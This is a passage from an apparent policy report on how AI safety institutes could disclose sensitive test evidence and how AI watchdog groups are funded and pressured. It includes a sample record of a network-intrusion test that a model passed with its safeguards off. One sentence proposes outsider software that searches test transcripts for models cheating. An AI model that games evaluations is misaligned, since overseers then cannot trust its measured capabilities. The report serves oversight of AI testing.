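Outsiders have the most trouble getting this information where it matters most. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes and found that public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the information was sensitive. For the same reason, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests of AI. They did not measure whether this works better. Since it leaves the most sensitive evidence with officials, it is worth finding safe ways to let a few outsiders see that evidence.

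### Comparing the safeguards

All six of the main safeguards already operate in other fields.

| Safeguard | Who already uses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The European Medicines Agency, under its policy 0070 | Readers cannot judge what officials removed |
| Delayed publication | Google's Project Zero, which normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details | The news may come too late to affect a decision |
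| Secure reading room | Britain's Office for National Statistics, for accredited researchers who analyse confidential data | Few people can use it, and officials check what they take out |
| Security-cleared outsiders | Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer who reads secret material and writes public reports | Ministers choose the reviewer |
| Court protective order | American courts, and the US nuclear regulator in its licensing hearings | It requires a legal case, and the people who see the records cannot discuss them publicly |
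| Public log of withheld records | American agencies in records lawsuits, through the Vaughn index | Officials can make the entries vague |

Redaction, delay and a log give everybody a little information, while reading rooms, cleared reviewers and protective orders give a few people much more but require them to keep most of it secret. A watchdog that accepts secrecy in exchange for access may learn that an institute made a serious mistake and be unable to say so. It should insist beforehand on the right to publish its conclusion, even if it cannot publish the evidence. The Independent Reviewer's public reports work on roughly that basis.

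Cleared reviewers also depend on the government that appoints them. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which can read classified material about surveillance, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed three of its members. A panel reviewing an AI institute would need members whom the minister responsible for the institute could not dismiss.

An institute can let outsiders check documents without handing them over. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors get complete access to a mock model and mock data, develop their tests on those, and then have the tests run on the real ones. An institute could do the same with transcripts. It could release invented ones in the same format, let outsiders write software that searches for cheating or broken tools, run that software on the real transcripts and return only the totals. Outsiders would still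 have to trust that the staff had run it on all the real transcripts.

For work that has to happen on site, Charnock and colleagues list document rooms, escorts, temporary accounts and a record of every file a visitor opens. Such visits are common in other fields. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear sites, according to Casper and colleagues.

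Someone also has to settle disputes over what outsiders may see. Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data from the largest online platforms. A platform can object if it fears for its security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide the data. If the same rule applied to AI safety institutes, they would find blanket refusals harder to defend.

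Watchdogs should first ask for a public log of withheld records, because it takes little effort to produce and reveals almost nothing dangerous. Protect Democracy had to sue to get one, but an institute could publish its own every three months, giving each record's title, length, reason for secrecy and next review date. Entries on unreleased models could wait until launch. A cleared reviewer could compare a sample of the log with the institute's files to discourage vague or missing entries.

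### A disclosure record for one model

An institute could use several of these safeguards in a one-page record for each model it tests. The example below covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the Zero Energy test. It draws on AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and on the accounts by Help Net Security and by Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Italics mark details the institute would fill in.

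| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI; *exact version and test dates* |
| Terms | *The agreement that covered the test, the level of access and the number of days allowed* |
| Conflicts of interest | *Staff or advisers with a stake in OpenAI, and what the institute did about it* |
| Test | Take control of the research section of a fictional company's network, with no planted weaknesses |
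| Who built it | The institute, with the security company SpecterOps; the National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security design |
| Conditions | Model's safeguards off, internet off, automatic defences on, no human defenders |
| Result | 12 successes in 12 attempts (95% interval: 76 to 100%) |
| Comparison | GPT-6 Astra: 11 successes in 11 completed attempts, with one more cut short by a technical fault; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |
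| Typical run | Median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 |
| Known faults | A router error let models reach protected internal systems from the start; one Windows security feature was off |
| Not tested | How much the model helps a human attacker; attacks on a network with active defenders |
| Advice to the company | *Date, general subject, and whether OpenAI acted on it, acted in part or declined* |
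| Withheld | Transcripts, attack tools and details of the weaknesses, as dangerous knowledge; *who decided, and when they will review it* |

The interval comes from the Wilson formula. Even after 12 successes in 12 attempts, the true success rate could still be about three in four.

Most of the entries are already public, so the record would add little risk. Its main benefit would be letting readers compare the facts in one place. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra's time at just over five hours, while Help Net Security reported a median of 15.4 hours. The shorter figure is probably the fastest run. A field that always gives the median would prevent that confusion.

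The record would also let outsiders question the institute's interpretation. The institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. A model that succeeds every time may well be capable of more, and a larger budget or better tools could improve its performance. But the router error made the test easier than the institute intended, so the same score may overstate how well the models would do from outside the network. Readers can see that both may be true only if the institute reports the test's faults with the score.

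Definitions would also be easier to compare. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while the institute reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network every time it completed a run. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy had no human defenders, and the record would include that fact.

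Outsiders would still need the logs to confirm that a technical fault, not a failure by the model, ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. One visit to a secure reading room would be enough for that. Repeating the whole test would be harder. Twelve runs at the median cost come to only about $2,000, but outsiders lack the simulated network and a version of the model with its safeguards off.

Companies would probably object most to the entry on advice. It could have shown whether Anthropic, before releasing the model, fixed the flaws that a member of the House of Lords raised in June 2026, without describing how those flaws worked. Developers that ignore warnings have the most to lose from such an entry and are the most likely to threaten to withdraw. The institute could offer them a fixed delay, perhaps 90 days, but if companies could veto the entry, they would do so when the public most needed to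 read it.

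## Who pays for the watchdogs, and who checks them?

Anyone who asks an AI safety institute to list its conflicts of interest should expect to be asked about their own. Most groups that watch these public bodies depend on a few wealthy donors. Some also work for the institutes they comment on, or need AI companies to give them access to models.

### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grant-maker gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, also funds AI safety groups, and he led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns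 on extreme risks from technology, owes its size to a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, then worth about $665 million, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

Groups that focus on civil rights, privacy and work tend to have other backers. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years for the Humanity AI programme. In Britain the Nuffield Foundation, a charity funded by a car manufacturer's endowment, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018.

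Some groups have closer ties to AI companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) has long listed Google, Meta and Microsoft among its donors. Brad Carson, who co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, also helps to lead Public First Action, a political group that received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. The two organisations are separate, but a reader of Carson's views on AI testing would want to know about the gift.

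These ties may well influence which subjects get studied, but they don't show that donors dictate conclusions. If one funder supports most of a field, people in it learn which proposals win grants, and a group that offends the funder has few other places to seek money. The same donor may also support several seemingly independent voices in a debate. In 2023 RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy for work that included AI. That December, leaders of both parties on the House science committee questioned NIST's plan to partner with RAND on AI safety research and asked for open competition.

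Tax filings reveal some of the watchdogs' funding. American charities must publish a yearly form, the 990, with their income, spending and highest salaries, but most may black out their donors' names. Private foundations must list their grants, so searching their filings is often the way to find a charity's backers. This method can miss money that passes through a limited company or a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends gifts.

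The Midas Project, a one-man watchdog over AI companies, took in less than $75,000 in a year, according to its founder. Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, says that Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI laws, had received over $50 million from industry backers, including OpenAI leaders. That is more than 600 times the Midas Project's income. The OpenAI Foundation, which remains closely tied to the company, has assets of about $130 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). If it became a major funder of AI watchdogs, it could help many poorly funded groups but also make most of them reluctant to criticise OpenAI.

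### Working for the people one judges

METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. In 2023, under an earlier name, it also became a partner of the British taskforce that turned into the institute. METR would therefore be criticising a partner if it called one of the institute's tests weak, and a company whose next model it hopes to test if it said a developer had misled the institute. It may well speak out in both cases, but readers can't know what it chose not to say.

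AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, has a similar mixture of roles. Miles Brundage founded it after leading policy research at OpenAI (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI has since piloted an evaluation with Google DeepMind in which Google could not see the test prompts (MINT Research, 2026, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*). It also endorsed an Illinois law that will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028, which will create demand for the kind of work AVERI piloted. The law may also be a good one, and people who understand audits are the most likely to support it, so it is sensible for AVERI to declare its interest and argue for the law on its merits.

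People move between AI companies, non-profits and government safety institutes. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the non-profit from which METR grew, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the American institute. Elizabeth Kelly, that institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Jade Leung helped start the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, then worked at OpenAI and later became the British institute's chief technology officer.

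A ban on such moves would exclude many of the few people who can judge a model evaluation. A waiting period before someone works on a former employer's case would lose much less expertise, but it would not address conflicts involving future employers. A researcher who hopes for a job at the institute has a reason to go easy on it, and registers of interests do not record such hopes.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

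Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. OpenAI countersued in April 2025, accusing him of "continued attacks" that included a "fake takeover bid" (OpenAI, 2025). That summer the company began sending subpoenas to non-profits that had criticised its plans. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven recipients.

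According to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, OpenAI wanted to know all the funders of Tyler Johnston's group, the Midas Project, with dates and amounts, and demanded every document the group held about the company's structure. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk. But his group had co-published a critical report on OpenAI that drew on confidential conversations with former employees, and full compliance would have exposed them. A watchdog whose sources are officials inside an institute could face the same demand.

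Another recipient was Encode, a policy group with three staff that had worked on SB 53, California's law on transparency and whistleblowing at large AI companies. A sheriff's deputy served its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home during dinner. *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by thezvi that is hostile to OpenAI, reproduces the nine requests. Five concerned the involvement of Musk or his associates, and one concerned bids to buy OpenAI. The other three asked for a list of all Encode's funders, everything it had on OpenAI's governance, and everything it had on SB 53.

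Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called this a routine step in a lawsuit. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was backing it. He also said that "all documents" was standard opening language that lawyers negotiate down, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. He gave a similar reason for subpoenaing the Midas Project, which he said had campaigned in support of Musk's position. Some of his colleagues were unconvinced. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI but warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

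Kwon's statement explains why OpenAI asked about Musk, particularly in its questions to Encode, which had chosen to enter the case, but not why OpenAI needed a group's correspondence about a state law. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the links to Musk were so speculative that it was hard to see how even the funding questions were relevant to the lawsuit.

OpenAI seems to have obtained little. Encode objected and withheld its private communications, and Calvin said the company never replied to the objection. Kwon said Calvin's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to hand over the rest, and that the time for gathering evidence had closed. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that in August 2025 a magistrate judge had blocked further inquiry into Musk's $97.4 billion bid and any role Meta played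 in it. The court had also remarked on how much OpenAI was seeking. But that order concerned the bid and did not settle whether a company may demand a critic's donor list. SB 53 became law that autumn, OpenAI completed its restructuring in October, and by May 2026 it had beaten Musk at trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026).

The dispute still burdened the groups. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Every insurer Johnston approached for legal insurance turned him down, at least one because of the dispute. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* quotes him telling an interviewer that the industry "is ready to play hardball".

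Calvin also alleged that OpenAI had asked California's governor to exempt from SB 53 any company that does evaluation work with the federal government. In defending OpenAI's record, Kwon mentioned that it was one of the few companies that tested with the American and British institutes. When a company cites such tests as a reason to trust it or exempt it from a law, outsiders have a strong reason to ask how good the tests are.

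### Investigations by politicians

Politicians have also investigated the groups. In late 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI had registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal. He objected to the Centre's public comments to the US government and to its co-hosting of a San Francisco conference on companies' safety frameworks, according to *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*, a tracker by ICNL, which defends the legal rights of non-profits. A British requester had tried to obtain the guest list for this invitation-only conference from the institute that September.

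Cruz then became chairman of the Senate commerce committee and turned to the Future of Privacy Forum, which had received federal grants for work on AI and belonged to the American institute's consortium of outside organisations. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he accused the "woke AI nonprofit" of using the grants to promote left-wing state laws. Watchdogs should take seriously his claim that, after President Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI, the group retitled its old press release about the grants to remove its mention of the order. A group that asks an institute to account for pages missing from its website should be open about changes to its own.

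In 2026 the main accusation was foreign influence. In a July letter, six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups in debates over AI infrastructure and technology policy (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They wanted to know whether any organisation that lobbies on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as a foreign agent. Their evidence came mostly from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, and from news reports about groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in China. They also cited an OpenAI report on Chinese influence operations. The House science committee sent letters on the same theme to the Sierra Club, 350.org and other environmental groups, according to ICNL.

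The chairman of the House energy committee, Brett Guthrie, wanted to know who was "bankrolling the disinformation campaign" against data centres, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 21 July the House tax committee subpoenaed the People's Forum, a New York activist group with links to Singham, for details of its donors and foreign contracts. The group's director called the subpoena an attack on free speech (Sundaram, 2026, *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*).

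Covert foreign money in a policy debate is a real concern, so it was fair for OpenAI, Cruz and Guthrie to ask who pays. But most of these letters concern campaigns against data centres, not scrutiny of AI institutes, and a request that covers everyone who lobbies on AI infrastructure treats opposition as grounds for suspicion. Groups that already publish their funders have much less to fear from such letters, and can refuse a wider search without seeming to hide something.

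### Paying for independence

Every source of money gives somebody influence over the watchdog.

| Source | Example and sum | Who could use it as leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Humanity AI: $500 million over five years | A few donors, who can change their priorities |
| Payment for taking part in official cases | California's utility regulator: millions of dollars a year across all groups | The regulator, which decides what each contribution was worth |
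| Public grant | Finance Watch and one other group: up to €6 million from 2017 to 2020 | The politicians who renew it |
| One company's trust | Meta's Oversight Board: $130 million at the start | The company |
| Levy on the industry | Proposals only | Whoever sets the rate and shares out the money |

In California, a group that takes part in a case before the Public Utilities Commission can claim back its lawyers' and experts' fees. It gives notice at the start, with an estimate of its costs, and files an itemised claim after the decision. The commission approves the claim if the group made a "substantial contribution" to the outcome and could not easily have afforded to take part otherwise. The utility pays and recovers the money from its customers. This rewards useful work rather than mere opposition. But small groups have to wait for their money, sometimes more than a year, and the agency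 they are criticising decides whether they helped. The method also needs formal cases, which the AI institutes don't have. It would suit the licensing regulator that British MPs proposed in November 2026.

Finance Watch began in 2011, after members of the European Parliament complained that they heard from bank lobbyists and hardly anyone else. A 2017 EU regulation set aside up to €6 million for it and Better Finance, an investors' group, until the end of 2020. That came to about €1.6 million a year between them, and the grants could cover no more than 60% of their costs. The EU has since continued its support. EU institutions could fund a watchdog over the AI Office in the same way, but the group would then be criticising its own funder. In 2025 conservative members of the Parliament attacked EU grants to environmental groups, arguing that some of the money paid for lobbying.

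A levy would make the companies pay without letting any one of them choose the recipients. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, suggests an industry-supported fund like those that extended internet access in the United States. It calls the Board's reliance on Meta, its only contributor, a vulnerability. Even a levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $500,000 a year from a developer just over the Illinois threshold, more than six times the Midas Project's income.

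The difficulty is deciding who distributes the money. Ministers could withhold it from groups that criticise their institute, and companies could favour the gentlest groups. A panel that neither can dismiss would be safer, though companies might still challenge the levy in court. The American internet fund survived such a challenge at the Supreme Court only in 2025, after years of litigation.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes a different solution for company auditors. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, so insurers would lose money if their assessments were wrong. This would do little for groups that watch public bodies, because an institute's weak test rarely leads to an insurance payout.

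### Whom the watchdogs represent

Watchdog groups are unelected, so their claim to speak for the public depends on who takes part in their work and who is admitted to official meetings. Few civil society groups were admitted to Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where the government launched its institute. Seven organisations and five individual experts signed the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They admitted that they were a "limited few" who could not speak for all the communities AI affects, particularly outside rich countries. Trade unions and dozens of other groups had protested beforehand that the summit left out the people whose jobs and rights were most at stake.

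The signatories also demanded that any institute that came out of the summit study AI where people use it, not only in laboratories, and that its research be clearly independent of industry. They gave priority to discrimination and other present harms, but fifteen months later ministers excluded bias from the British institute's work.

Groups that fear an AI catastrophe ask whether an institute's testers gave a model enough computing power and good enough tools to reveal that it could attack a network or help to make a weapon. A civil rights group is more likely to ask who independently tests the software that summarises asylum claims, and why the institute doesn't. An institute could satisfy one side completely while ignoring the other, and officials who want to avoid criticism can choose which side to consult.

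The two camps cooperate on openness. Black Voters Matter Fund and Common Cause signed a July 2026 letter to Congress, published by Public Citizen, alongside Encode and the Future of Life Institute. The September letter about the White House testing framework, which Americans for Responsible Innovation led with CDT, appealed both to democratic values and to America's lead over China. Its signatories could agree that the public should see the rules without agreeing on what the tests should measure, a question that will divide them once the rules are public.

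In a September 2026 paper on outside assessment of AI companies, CDT warned of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established firms from new competitors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). CDT added that the industry's own proposals deal mainly with catastrophic risk and so could overlook harm to civil rights and freedoms. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, and OpenAI supports it. Evaluators who spend years at one company would be in much the same position as the Australian inspectors who kept returning to the same firms.

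Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, adds that outside testers cannot change what companies do "without a complementary suite of tools", and points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. She led responsible AI strategy at Meta between jobs at non-profits. CDT has corporate donors, which give it a reason to be gentle with industry, so its warning about capture carries some extra weight. It is less clear that the warning applies to government evaluators. They don't need a company's fee, though the British and American ones do need access to its models.

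### What a watchdog should publish about itself

Charity regulators check whether a group obeys charity law, and courts can punish it for libel. Neither checks whether its criticism of an institute is fair, so rivals and journalists have to do that. They would need to see the following:

- **Money:** every funder that provides more than 5% of income, with the amount and purpose, and any stake its main donors hold in AI companies.
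- **Help in kind:** free model access, computing credits, travel and office space.
- **Work for public bodies:** contracts, grants and advisory seats at any institute or regulator the group comments on.
- **Access terms:** whether a company or an institute can see, delay or change a report before publication.
- **People:** senior staff's previous employers and shares in AI companies, and who stood aside from which project.
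- **Stake in the outcome:** any law the group supports that would bring it work or money.
- **Mandate:** whether it has members, whom it consulted, and which affected groups it did not reach.
- **Corrections:** mistakes it has found in its own work, and earlier versions of pages it has changed.

Watchdogs should not publish the names of officials who pass them information, because doing so would end some officials' careers and silence the rest. Small donors also have a good claim to privacy, especially where politicians are looking for foreign agents. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that California could not require every charity to give the state the names of its major donors, because the requirement might deter people from giving. A group that voluntarily names its largest funders does not raise that problem, provided it tells them before they give. It may lose a donor who insists on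 secrecy, but a watchdog that campaigns for open government would find it hard to justify keeping one.
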